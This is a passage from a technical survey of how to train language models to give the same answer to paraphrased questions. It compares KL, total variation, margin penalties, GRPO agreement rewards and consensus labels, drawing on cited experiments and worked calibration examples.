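The same approximation explains why total variation and flips are nearly equal. Each question adds about p(1 − p) times the change in its margin to the total variation, so near-ties add the most, and they are also the questions that flip. If margins are spread evenly and only two answers compete, total variation and flips are exactly equal for small changes. Real margins are more crowded near zero, which raises the ratio of flips to total variation. Tokens outside the top two lower it by adding total variation without causing flips. These effects largely cancelled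 out in Felicio's data, but they may not for yes/no questions, which have no other tokens to lower the ratio.

### Why averages of KL mislead

Most of the variation in KL's conversion factor came from averaging. For example, two sets of 100 questions both have a mean KL of 0.01 if every question in the first has a KL of 0.01, while one question in the second has a KL of 1 and the rest have a KL of 0. But the mean of the square roots is 0.1 in the first set and 0.01 in the second. Since flips follow the square root of each question's KL, the first set will usually have more flips.

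This happened in real solutions to school mathematics problems, where a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence and there were fewer flips at the same mean KL than in ordinary prose. Total variation doesn't have this problem because it grows in proportion to the change at every token.

The effect could be large for paraphrases. The two pleural questions have a symmetric KL of 3.05, about the same as 3,800 near-tie pairs combined, each with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Training that fixed only the pleural pair would lower the mean divergence more than training that fixed a thousand near-ties.

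Felicio also checked how often each measure gets a comparison wrong, by giving the smaller value to the copy with more flips. She counted only comparisons in which the flip rates differed by at least 10%:

| What is compared | Wrong by KL | Wrong by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model on one text collection | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Copies of one model across text collections | 8.1% | 0.7% |
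| Copies across models and text collections | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL is reliable as long as the original model and the text stay the same, because the number of near-ties is then fixed. Consistency training changes the model whose near-ties matter, so a comparison before and after training is more like the last row than the first, even with the same test questions.

Felicio wrote down predictions before testing on new material. On computer code, the ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models, while three predictions about KL failed for at least half of them. In a test on three more models, one had a ratio of only 0.91 on code. Near-equality is therefore a good rule of thumb for these alterations, but it has exceptions.

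### A model that chooses from a list

Next-token prediction involves the whole vocabulary, unlike a yes/no question. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, repeated the comparison on a model with a closed set of answers. Laya, their model, has 421 million weights, reads a text and a question, and gives a probability for each of several named options. They counted how many answers changed per unit of total variation:

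| Alteration | Question types seen in training | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding weights | 0.92 | 1.83 |
| Removing parts of layers or single weights | 0.87 | 1.81 |
| Deleting whole layers | 0.07 | 0.59 |

The results from rounding on familiar questions agree with Felicio's, but those from deleting layers don't, because deletion changed the model's confidence much more than its choices. With the top seven layers deleted, mean confidence fell from 92% to 35% and total variation was 57%, but only 1% of the answers changed. Total variation is as misleading as KL when a change mostly rescales the probabilities. Consistency training could well cause such a change, since its loss acts directly on confidence.

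The higher ratio on public benchmarks probably comes from near-ties. Laya had a margin below 1 on 59% of the benchmark questions, compared with 4% of the familiar ones. Khan and Tiwari had wrongly predicted a ratio below 0.6. They suggest near-ties as a likely reason for the higher ratio but did not test this separately.

### From changed weights to changed wording

Felicio, like Khan and Tiwari, changed the weights and kept the prompt fixed, whereas a paraphrase does the reverse. The bounds are mathematical, so they hold in both cases, but the observed link between total variation and flips is only a hypothesis for paraphrases. Felicio also did not test fine-tuning or image inputs, and warns that adapters need to be checked.

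There is better evidence for part of the hypothesis, that paraphrase flips are concentrated among near-ties. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) relates flips in medical vision-language models to entropy, which with two answers is highest when the margin is zero. After LoRA training, a model still changed its answer under paraphrase on 114 of 861 chest X-ray questions. A randomly chosen question from these 114 has higher entropy than a randomly chosen stable one about 82% of the time. Only ten of the 114 flips involved paraphrases that changed or reversed the question's meaning, so bad paraphrases don't explain the result. *Consistent but Dangerous* and the other MedGemma papers don't break flips down by margin.

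The same pattern holds for other changes to the input. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six language models on French questions before and after altering the text. Correct answers became wrong most often in the quarter of questions with the smallest gap between the top two answers.

Answers can also flip when the margin is far from zero. The first pleural question had a margin of 8.75, and its paraphrase still got the opposite answer. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) found a similar exception after quantization. In models trained to score responses, at least 89% of the flips had margins within twice the typical size of the noise. Some general language models used as judges also flipped at margins three to five times the typical size of the noise, where random noise should cause almost no flips.

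A paraphrase may also change margins systematically, unlike random noise. Compression moved margins towards zero about as often as away from it. But in *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), adding irrelevant text to prompts for multimodal models changed a margin m to roughly am + b, with the same a and b across questions. If b is negative, many weak yes answers become no and few change in the other direction. The number of flips then depends on how many margins lie just above zero, so a benchmark with mostly yes answers could give a different result from one with mostly no answers.

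Sadanandan and Behzadan's adapter reduced MedGemma's mean margin difference more than it reduced the flip rate, as we would expect if training had also moved more margins close to zero. On MIMIC-CXR, though, the discrepancy amounts to only two or three flipped questions.

Margins can also show which answers are unlikely to flip. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) prove that an image classifier's answer can flip only if its margin is at most √2 times the distance its logits move. They measured these movements on unlabelled images under mild changes such as blurring and rotation, then used a high percentile as a threshold. For a new image of the same kind, the chance that its margin exceeds the threshold and its answer still flips stays below a level chosen in advance. This limit held in all 84 runs. The same procedure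 would work with paraphrases, provided the new questions and paraphrases resemble those used to set the threshold.

### Losses that act on near-ties

If the aim is to prevent flips, the loss should put more weight on pairs near zero. Total variation does this. Its derivative with respect to a margin is p(1 − p), which is largest at a tie. The table compares how strongly three losses push the margins of the near-tie pair and the confident pair:

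| Loss | Near-tie pair (0.51 and 0.49) | Confident pair (0.99 and 0.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric KL | 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.16 and 0.54 |
| Total variation | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.01 and 0.21 |
| Cross-entropy on "yes" | 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.01 and 0.30 |

By the yes/no formula, total variation is proportional to symmetric KL divided by the gap between the margins, so it gives less weight than symmetric KL does to pairs whose margins are far apart.

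Total variation, however, gives almost no gradient when a model gives confident but opposite answers to two paraphrases. With margins of 8.75 and −8.75, the gradient on each is only 0.00016. A related problem occurs in speculative decoding, where a small model proposes tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them. With sampling, the chance of acceptance is one minus the total variation between the two models' distributions. *LK Losses* (2026) shows that the gradient of total variation is tiny when an untrained small model is still far from the large one. *AngelSpec* (2026) therefore starts mainly with KL and shifts towards total variation as the distributions begin to overlap. A similar schedule could suit paraphrases, using KL to reduce the confident contradictions before switching to total variation.

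Total variation still pulls the near-tie pair towards zero, so it needs another term to decide which answer both wordings should give. A margin penalty could supply this by pushing answers away from zero until they reach a set distance. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, tested such a penalty on a different source of flips. When a computer processes a prompt together with others, it may add numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding errors can change the top token. Their loss adds

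max(0, threshold − gap between the top two logits)

to cross-entropy, with the threshold set at twice a high percentile of the measured noise. On school mathematics problems, this reduced token flips by 35%, and the share of outputs that changed anywhere fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, with larger thresholds costing more. The flips that remained had the same typical gap as before, so the penalty made near-ties rarer without making the remaining ones any safer.

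This penalty would be harmful if applied separately to each paraphrase. It widens the lead of whichever token is already on top, which makes sense when two runs differ only by rounding errors. But if two paraphrases had margins of +0.1 and −0.1, it would push one towards a firm yes and the other towards a firm no. Both paraphrases need the same target, either the correct answer or a consensus label.

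Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty had also tried a penalty that favours the correct token. It backfired by raising low-ranked tokens until they nearly tied with the top-ranked one, and the median gap fell from 1.125 to 0.625. Yes/no questions are less prone to this because they have no low-ranked answers to raise, but the two answers must still pass through a tie before a wrong answer can become right.

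Image classification provides some further evidence that protecting margins can reduce flips. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) studies images that an old model classified correctly and its updated version got wrong. On CIFAR100, a standard set of small images, the paper's method cut the share of such images from 14.0% to 9.3%, with slightly fewer errors overall. The method combines a term that protects the margins of the old classes with imitation of two earlier models. Imitating those models through KL or by matching their logits gave the same flip rate, so the choice of distance mattered little there. However, these flips come from retraining rather than paraphrasing, and the margin term may not account for the whole reduction.

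Weighting can also depend on how confident the model is on each wording. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) finds the majority answer across several versions of a prompt, selects the versions where the model gives that answer most confidently, and trains the model to match those responses on the remaining versions. This moves the uncertain wordings towards a confident answer, so the wordings are less likely to converge near a tie. It is the closest existing method to near-tie weighting for reworded prompts, though it doesn't give more weight to questions close to a tie. If the majority answer is wrong, the method will make the error more consistent.

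For written-out answers, it is uncertain even whether a lower training loss makes the final answer more consistent. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) penalises differences in token probabilities between an original and an altered prompt. The paper explicitly leaves open whether a lower penalty makes the extracted answers agree more often. A single token can change the answer, and many tokens may have no effect on it.

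No published experiment seems to have trained a model on paraphrases with total variation or an explicit margin penalty, so the case for them rests on the arithmetic and on results from other kinds of answer flips. Any such experiment should include ordinary cross-entropy as a baseline, because its gradient is also large at near-ties and almost zero once the model is confidently correct. Unlike the gradient of total variation, it stays large when the model is confidently wrong.

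## Training on the final answer: labels and rewards

The simplest way to train on final answers is to give every wording of a question the same correct label and fine-tune with cross-entropy. This loss never compares two wordings directly. When correct answers are unavailable, training can use a consensus label or reward the model when its sampled answers agree.

### One label for every wording

Choi combines shared labels with a written exercise. His prompt tells the model to restate the question, write a paraphrase, check that the same option is still correct and then answer. He trained LoRA adapters for three small models on the training part of RoParQ, which has 2,194 general-knowledge and 4,998 mathematical questions. The table gives accuracy and XParaCon, his consistency score, before and after training:

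| Model | General knowledge, accuracy | General knowledge, XParaCon | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, XParaCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1%, 79.8% | 2.19, 2.63 | 73.8%, 68.5% | 1.92, 2.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7%, 73.5% | 2.66, 2.85 | 34.4%, 40.5% | 2.73, 2.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2%, 82.1% | 2.85, 2.92 | 94.2%, 95.1% | 4.49, 4.86 |

On general knowledge, all three models improved on both measures. For Llama, the average standard deviation between wordings fell from 0.22 to 0.16. On mathematics, Llama became more consistent but lost five points of accuracy, while Mistral gained six points and became slightly less consistent.

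It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from training. The fine-tuned models got the restate-and-paraphrase prompt during the test, but the untrained models got an ordinary one, so the prompt alone may explain part of the gain. Llama's gain is also suspect because Choi filtered the questions with the untrained Llama, so almost any change to that model would make it look more consistent on them. The model gives only one answer per prompt, so the loss doesn't measure whether two wordings get the same answer.

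In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) train a model in two stages. They first fine-tune it on reworded versions of its instructions. The fine-tuned model then rates similar responses to an instruction, and further training, which uses no human preference data, favours the responses it rates higher.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) includes a later test of this method on Llama-3.1-8B. The model had to answer open questions in several sentences after a search program had given it passages from Wikipedia. A larger model judged whether each answer was correct and whether the answers to different wordings carried the same information:

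| Training | ELI5, accuracy | ELI5, consistency | Natural Questions, accuracy | Natural Questions, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 53.2% |
| Reference answer for every wording | 51.0% | 40.8% | 22.0% | 36.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues' two stages | 58.1% | 49.0% | 53.0% | 52.1% |

The two-stage method did much better than reference answers alone, but both left the model worse than it was without training. Long reference answers make poor labels because cross-entropy rewards the model for reproducing the exact text. If the reference gives a date as "November 16th, 2025", the loss penalises "Nov. 16, 2025" as well as a wrong date. Yes/no questions avoid this problem because the label is the decision itself. The fall from 61% to 22% is so large that unsuitable training settings may also have contributed.

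### From labels to rewards

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each finished output, so it can ignore how an answer is phrased. Most work on consistency uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning in 2024. One training step works as follows:

1. Sample a group of outputs to the same prompt, typically four to eight.
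2. Give each output a reward r.
3. Convert the rewards to advantages, A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation).
4. Raise the probability of the tokens in outputs with a positive advantage and lower it for those with a negative one. A limit on the size of each change keeps the training stable.

Suppose six of eight outputs answer yes, two answer no, and yes is correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each yes has an advantage of 0.58 and each no has an advantage of −1.73, so the next update makes yes more likely. Many versions also subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, which limits how far training can change the model.

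To train for consistency, researchers reward a model when its answers to different wordings of a question agree. They either replace the reward for a correct answer with this one or add the two together. Methods define agreement in very different ways.

### Rewards for similar text

The Capital One and University of Maryland researchers behind *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* call their method Paraphrased Set GRPO. They sample four outputs for each of six paraphrases and score each output o by

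r(o) = average of sim(o, o′) over the outputs o′ for the other paraphrases

To save time, they compare each output with only three others, each from a different paraphrase. The similarity measure sim is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It counts how many words or short word sequences two texts share and penalizes texts that are too short.

For questions with short answers, they add a second reward of equal weight for word overlap with the correct answer. The table gives exact-match accuracy followed by consistency for Llama-3.1-8B:

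| Question set | No training | Correct label for every wording | Similarity and accuracy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 56.0%, 77.8% | 24.0%, 58.2% | 77.0%, 91.3% |
| HotpotQA | 37.0%, 62.5% | 39.7%, 70.5% | 45.0%, 73.6% |
| MuSiQue | 8.0%, 48.2% | 22.0%, 69.3% | 23.0%, 72.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 28.0%, 65.5% | 33.0%, 66.2% | 39.0%, 77.8% |

The combined reward did best on every set, though on MuSiQue it was only slightly ahead of labels. The untrained model's accuracies are all whole percentages, which suggests test sets of about 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

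A test on the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B separates the two rewards. It also reports how often the correct answer appears anywhere in the output:

| Reward (TriviaQA) | Exact match | Correct answer anywhere | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% |
| Similarity | 51.5% | 59.0% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy | 54.0% | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Both | 60.0% | 68.0% | 81.8% |

With the similarity reward alone, exact matches rose by 9.5 points, but the correct answer appeared somewhere in the output only one point more often. Most of the apparent gain in accuracy therefore came from removing surplus words. We would expect this from a reward for word overlap, because removing those words makes outputs more alike. Training with both rewards did add knowledge, or at least improve the use of the retrieved passages, since the correct answer appeared ten points more often.

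For open questions, training used only the similarity reward and a small KL penalty. On ELI5, Llama's consistency rose from 62.8% to 72.7% and its accuracy from 74% to 78%. On Natural Questions, consistency rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, but accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. Replacing BLEU with BERTScore, which compares meaning using a language model's vectors, gave almost the same consistency (60.1%) even though the answers shared less wording, so the gain on Natural Questions doesn't depend on rewarding copied phrases.

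Paraphrased Set GRPO rewards word overlap between outputs, which can differ from agreement between their decisions. "There is a pleural effusion" and "There is no pleural effusion" contradict each other but share four of their five words, so they get a single-word BLEU of 0.8. "Yes" and "There is a pleural effusion" can express the same decision but get 0. The reward measures whether two decisions match only when every output is a single word.

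Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use a reward that is even further from the decision. They compute the entropy H of the symbols in each response, which is high when the text uses many different symbols about equally often. Their reward is

R = α × (normalised H) + β × (1 − average gap in H between paired prompts / largest gap)

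with α + β = 1. The pairs are questions about jobs and investments that differ in whether the user is male or female, so they test sensitivity to the user's gender and not to paraphrase. But "Sell the bonds and keep the stocks" has exactly the same entropy as "Sell the stocks and keep the bonds". A model could give men and women opposite advice and still get the full reward for consistency.

The measured effect is also weak. Prabhune and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B for 250 steps. On job questions, the average entropy was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. On investment questions, the gap shrank from 0.21 to 0.03. Neither gap was statistically significant before training (p = 0.07 and 0.16). Of the 51 individual questions in their tables, three had a significant gap before training and two afterwards, about as many as chance would produce.

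### Rewards for the same decision

Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Interrogation*, do score decisions. Their vision-language model reasons in writing about a photograph and ends with True or False, which a program reads. Each question comes with an altered version whose answer has a known relation to the original's. Cropping the photo without cutting out the objects keeps the answer the same. Swapping the objects in "Is A left of B?" reverses it, as does mirroring the image. The reward for a pair of answers y and y′ is

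r(y, y′) = 1 if y′ is the answer that y implies, and 0 otherwise

The method does not require correct answers. Most of these alterations are not paraphrases, but the reversals are also useful because a model that answers True to everything fails every pair whose answers should differ.

The researchers trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-VL on indoor photos, with questions about left and right, depth, size and distance. Rewarding consistency, which requires no labels, raised the seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%, while rewarding correct answers raised it to 79.6%. The three-billion-parameter model rose from 58.2% to 74.1% with the consistency reward and to 76.4% with the reward for correct answers. On street scenes, which were not in the training data, the larger model improved by 14.7 points with the consistency reward and 15.6 with the reward for correct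 answers. In a longer run on all four kinds of question, the model trained for consistency reached 83.8%. Training on correct answers reached 86.5%, but only 82.6% when a random fifth of the labels were wrong.

Rewarding agreement alone made this model more accurate on average because it started out right more often than wrong, and training strengthened its more frequent answer. The reward doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct, so a model that got every question wrong could earn the maximum. Where this model's usual answer is wrong, training should make the mistake more frequent.

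Results on counting are less convincing. The true counts ranged from 2 to 5, and a guess y for a true count t scored 1 − |y − t|/t, with a minimum of zero. The model scored 68.3% after consistency training and 68.8% after training on correct counts. Always answering 3 would score 71% if the four counts were equally common.

Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, combine accuracy and consistency:

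r = r_acc + 0.5 × r_con

Here r_acc is 1 for a correct answer. The consistency term r_con is 1 if the answers to two related questions are both right or both wrong, so it compares the correctness of the answers, not the answers themselves. The questions are related by logic rather than wording. For example, if a batter has hit the ball, the ball should be flying away from the batter. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and answers for 5,000 photographs, and some of its answers were wrong.

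The researchers tested the trained models on 686 photographs, each with a pair of questions whose answers people had checked. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 33.2% to 64.4%, and consistency rose from 41.9% to 69.3%. Part of the gain may come from better answer formatting. Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would get both right or both wrong half the time, but the untrained model did so for only 41.9% of pairs. It may have been failing systematically on one of the two kinds of question.

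It is unclear how much the consistency term contributed. Jing and colleagues' comparison "without" it lowers its weight from 0.5 to 0.3 instead of removing it, which reduced the share of pairs with both answers right to 60.3%. With r_con alone the share was 61.7%, but r_con still depends on GPT-4.1's answers to judge which outputs are right, so this run still used labels.

With the accuracy term, a correct answer always earns more on average than a wrong one. Suppose the model answers the related question correctly with probability a. Under the combined reward, a correct answer then earns an average of 0.5 + a more than a wrong one. Under r_con alone, the difference is 2a − 1, which is negative when the model usually gets the related question wrong. In that case, training on the consistency term alone would teach the model to get both questions wrong.

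In the same experiment, the researchers compared training with rewards (GRPO) to ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4.1's answers. Fine-tuning did slightly better on their own benchmark, getting both answers right for 67.0% of the pairs. But on V*Bench, a separate test of 191 questions about visual details, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 57.7% with fine-tuning and rose to 80.2% with GRPO. This is strong evidence for rewards over imitation here, but not for rewarding agreement in particular.

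*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the agreement term more directly by adding a bonus of λ × (agreement − chance agreement) to the reward for a correct answer. Changing λ from 0 to 0.5 affected consistency no more than changing the random seed, which moved it by 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points. A bonus of this kind also cancels out if all outputs in a group receive the same amount, because GRPO subtracts the group mean.

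### What an agreement reward optimises

Let p(a) be the probability of answer a under one wording and p′(a) its probability under another. If the model samples one answer from each distribution, they agree with probability

Σ p(a) p′(a)

Two identical 50/50 distributions agree only half the time. The sum reaches 1 only when both distributions put all their probability on the same answer, so the reward favours certainty as well as consistency. For yes/no questions, with p and p′ now standing for the two probabilities of yes, disagreement has the same two sources as in the measurement of flips, wording and chance:

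agreement = 1 − (p − p′)² − p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)

The reward penalises both, so it also penalises uncertainty within each wording:

| Probabilities of yes | Chance of agreement | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 1.0 and 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Going from the second row to the third makes the wordings less alike, yet the reward rises from 0.58 to 0.70.

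An agreement reward can make a model overconfident when its uncertainty is justified. Suppose 100 X-rays look the same to the model, and 70 of them show an effusion. A model that gives yes a probability of 70% under every wording is consistent and calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often it is right. Symmetric KL, Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation are all zero here, so a loss that matches distributions doesn't change the model. An agreement reward pushes both margins up, with a strength of 0.084 each, and continues until yes is almost certain.

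With greedy decoding, the user gains nothing from this, because the model already answered yes every time. With sampling, accuracy rises from 58% to 70%. But the model now gives yes a probability near 100% on all 100 X-rays, including the 30 without an effusion. If that probability is 99%, average cross-entropy on the correct answers rises from 0.61 to 1.39. A clinic that sends uncertain cases to a radiologist would no longer know which ones to send. Asking a reasoning model the same question many times would no longer reveal its uncertainty either, because every attempt would end in the same answer.

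Agreement rewards are not the only decision-level objectives with this effect:

| Objective | Probability of yes it favours for the 100 X-rays |
|---|---|
| Matching distributions | any shared value, so 70% can stay |
| Cross-entropy on each X-ray's correct answer | 70% |
| Cross-entropy on the consensus label | 100% |
| Reward for a correct sampled answer | 100% |
| Reward for agreement | 100% (or 0%) |

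If the model doesn't memorise individual images, cross-entropy training on the correct answers preserves its uncertainty, because 30 of the labels are "no". Rewarding correct answers doesn't preserve it, because always saying "yes" is right more often than saying "yes" 70% of the time. The loss of calibration therefore comes from scoring sampled answers, whether against each other or against the correct answer.

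A KL penalty reduces this effect but may have to be large. If the penalty has weight β and training uses the rewards without standardising them, the margin settles at

m = m₀ + (2p − 1) / β

where m₀ is the original margin, 0.85 for a probability of 70%. With β = 0.05, the value in the experiments on open questions, the margin would be about 21, which is practical certainty. Even with β = 1, the probability would rise to 81%.

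Uscidda and colleagues deliberately strengthen the pressure towards certainty. They sample eight answers to each version of a question and pair them to minimize agreement. Random guessing gets a reward of 0.5 under random matching but only about 0.2 under theirs. For two paraphrases and many samples, their reward approaches |p + p′ − 1|, which is 0 for two 50/50 distributions and 0.4 for two 70/30 distributions. Accuracy was also higher with their matching (76.8%) than with random matching (74.7%).

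They describe their method as minimising a distance between the two answer distributions, but their proof wrongly treats the negative of a minimum as the minimum of the negative. Matching the answers so that as many pairs as possible agree would compare the distributions, since the reward would be one minus their total variation distance and would equal 1 whenever the two distributions were identical. The method they define instead matches the answers so that as few pairs as possible agree.

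Certainty is less of a problem for their questions than for X-rays. They removed ambiguous pairs of objects, so every remaining question had a clear answer that a good model should be sure of. Certainty also moves margins away from zero, and most flips occur near zero. But none of the results above measures calibration, so we still don't know how much agreement rewards damage it in practice.

One possible remedy is to correct the reward for chance, as is done when measuring flips. Each output could earn its average agreement with outputs for the other wording, minus its average agreement with other outputs for its own wording. Training would then not tend to change two identical 70/30 distributions. None of the experiments above used this correction.

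### When every output gets the same reward

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, so if all eight outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model, apart from any KL penalty. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *COPO* that this happens whether the outputs are all right or all wrong. The learning signal fades as the model becomes certain, because its sampled answers are more often identical. For a yes/no question, eight sampled answers are all the same about 6% of the time if the more likely answer has a probability of 70%, 43% of the time at 90%, and 92% at 99%.

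For the two pleural questions, eight samples from the first wording will almost certainly all be yes, while about three of eight from the second will be. If each output's reward is its average agreement with the outputs for the other wording, every output for the first wording earns about 3/8, so training doesn't change the model's answers to it. For the second wording, each yes earns 1 and each no earns 0, so the model becomes more likely to answer yes. The model's confident answer to the first wording therefore acts as a label for the second, even if that answer is wrong.

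Dividing by the standard deviation gives a narrow majority the same effect as a unanimous vote. Suppose the other wording's eight answers split five to three in favour of yes. Each yes then gets a reward of 0.625 and each no gets 0.375, but after standardisation the advantages are the same as if all eight had been yes. If both wordings start at 50/50, the majority is a matter of luck, and training will strengthen whichever answer is ahead until one dominates.

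Han and colleagues argue that discarding groups without a signal wastes many samples, especially for small models, which often get every attempt wrong. Their method, COPO, also compares each question's average reward with the average over the whole batch, and relies more on this comparison when a question's answers are uniform. If the model gets every attempt at a question wrong, that question's reward is below the batch average, so training makes those answers less likely.

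This works because COPO rewards correct answers. If the reward measured only agreement, a question that got the same wrong answer under every wording would have the highest reward in the batch, so comparing rewards within the batch would reinforce the mistake.

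## Experiments that compare the two kinds of objective

Two 2026 studies of language models tested a label loss alone, which Sadanandan and Behzadan did not do with MedGemma-4B. *Flip-Flop Consistency* uses consensus labels, and Yu's *Vernier* uses correct labels. In both studies, most of the improvement in final answers came from training the model on the same label for different wordings of a prompt, and adding a divergence term helped little.

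### A label chosen by majority vote

*Flip-Flop Consistency*, by Parsa Hejabi and colleagues at the University of Southern California, trains without correct answers. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. Compute the answer distribution under every wording and note the most probable answer.
2. Take the answer that more than half of the wordings produce as the consensus label. If no answer has a majority, skip the question.
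3. Apply cross-entropy on the consensus label to every wording.
4. Pick the wordings that give the consensus label most confidently and average their distributions.
5. Add the KL divergence between each remaining wording and that average, as well as a Jensen–Shannon divergence among the confident wordings.

If all the wordings already give the same answer confidently, only the Jensen–Shannon part of step 5 applies.

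Suppose five wordings of a yes/no question have margins of 4, 3, 0.5, 0.2 and −1. The model answers yes to four of them, so yes is the consensus label. The average probability of yes is 97% for the two wordings on which the model is most confident, and the divergence term pulls the other three towards that figure. Swarm distillation, which trains the model to match its answers across wordings without a label, would pull all five towards their average of 68%.

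The example also suggests why the divergence term might add little. Cross-entropy on "yes" pushes the five margins up with strengths of 0.02, 0.05, 0.38, 0.45 and 0.73, so it already acts most strongly on the wordings where the model is unsure or favors "no". A target of 97% produces almost the same change as a target of 100%.

### Results on 11 datasets

Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 11 datasets with 4 to 15 prompt templates each. The tasks include choosing the ending of a story and judging whether one text follows from another. The researchers measured observed agreement between wordings and F1, which combines how often the model is right when it gives a label with how many of that label's cases it finds. The table shows average changes in percentage points:

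| Training | Agreement | Mean F1 | Spread of F1 across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 | −0.47 |
| Consensus label only | +11.68 | +8.36 | −3.05 |
| Consensus label and divergence | +11.62 | +8.94 | −3.29 |

The label term accounts for all of the gain in agreement and about 94% of the gain in F1. Adding the divergence raised F1 on nine of the 11 datasets, but three of them (HellaSwag, ANLI R3 and WinoGrande) accounted for most of the extra 0.58 points. Agreement rose on five datasets and fell on six. The researchers give one result for each dataset and objective, so we don't know how much these small differences would change in a second training run.

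The comparison also weights the two objectives unequally. On six of the datasets, the divergence term, which pulls towards the confident wordings, had a weight of at most 0.10, compared with 1.0 for the label term. A larger weight might have had a larger effect, though not necessarily a good one. On the three ANLI datasets, where the maximum weights were 0.015, 0.30 and 0.35, adding the divergence term lowered agreement by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.7 points respectively.

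One possible cause is that the divergence compares probabilities over the full vocabulary. If one template uses "True" as an answer where another uses "Yes", matching their distributions moves probability to a word that isn't one of the template's answer choices. This can't be the only cause, because RTE, a similar task, also had a maximum weight of 0.35 and its agreement rose by 1.7 points.

The final version of the paper, from July 2026, adds a second model, Llama-3.2-3B. The full method raised its agreement by 14.21 points and its F1 by 7.98. But the researchers did not train this model on consensus labels alone, so these results provide no further evidence about the divergence. The same is true of their transfer tests, in which they trained Qwen on one dataset and tested it on the others. F1 improved in 74 of 80 combinations and agreement in 64.

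### When the majority is wrong

The final version also reports how good the consensus labels are. Before training, Qwen's wordings produced a majority on 93.9% of the validation questions, and these majority answers had an average F1 of 59.5. Quality varied greatly between datasets:

| Dataset | F1 of the consensus labels | F1 before training | F1 after label training | F1 after swarm distillation | Agreement before and after label training |
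|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 89.2 | 85.4 | 96.2 | 84.7 | 85.2, 97.1 |
| HellaSwag | 37.8 | 35.4 | 67.6 | 34.9 | 50.9, 72.4 |
| CB | 35.8 | 31.7 | 32.1 | 34.3 | 46.7, 50.4 |
| WSC | 38.7 | 42.4 | 41.4 | 46.1 | 74.3, 75.9 |
| WiC | 1.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 14.6 | 85.0, 87.2 |

(The first column comes from validation questions and the others from test questions.)

On CB, WSC and WiC, training on the consensus made the answers more consistent but either hardly improved them or made them worse. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the consensus labels had an F1 of 1.2 out of 100. This suggests that the majority almost never answered "same meaning", though about half of the labels would still be right if the two answers are equally common. Training on such labels pushes the model towards collapse.

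F1 almost doubled on HellaSwag even though its consensus labels scored no higher than those of WSC. The HellaSwag labels still contained real information, because they scored above the 25 or so expected from guessing among four endings. WSC has only two options, so its score of 38.7 is no better than guessing. Errors in the HellaSwag labels could also fall on any of three wrong endings, which makes it harder for the model to learn a consistent mistake.

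Swarm distillation had the highest F1 of the three methods on every dataset where the consensus failed. This is only weak evidence, because two of these datasets are tiny: CB has 56 test questions and WSC has 95. But we would expect this result, since swarm distillation never commits the model to the majority answer.

Adding more wordings makes a majority vote less random but doesn't correct a shared error. If each wording independently has a 60% chance of giving the wrong one of two answers, the majority of five wordings is wrong 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. Real wordings aren't independent, but they can share a bias in the same way.

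Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, found such a bias in OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot actions. Its developers had fine-tuned it on a single wording for each task. In simulation it succeeded 85.6% of the time with that wording and 47.6% with a paraphrase. When Li and colleagues ran the model on three paraphrases at every step and chose the action closest to the other two, it succeeded only 53.2% of the time. This vote could cancel errors that differed between paraphrases, but not errors they shared.

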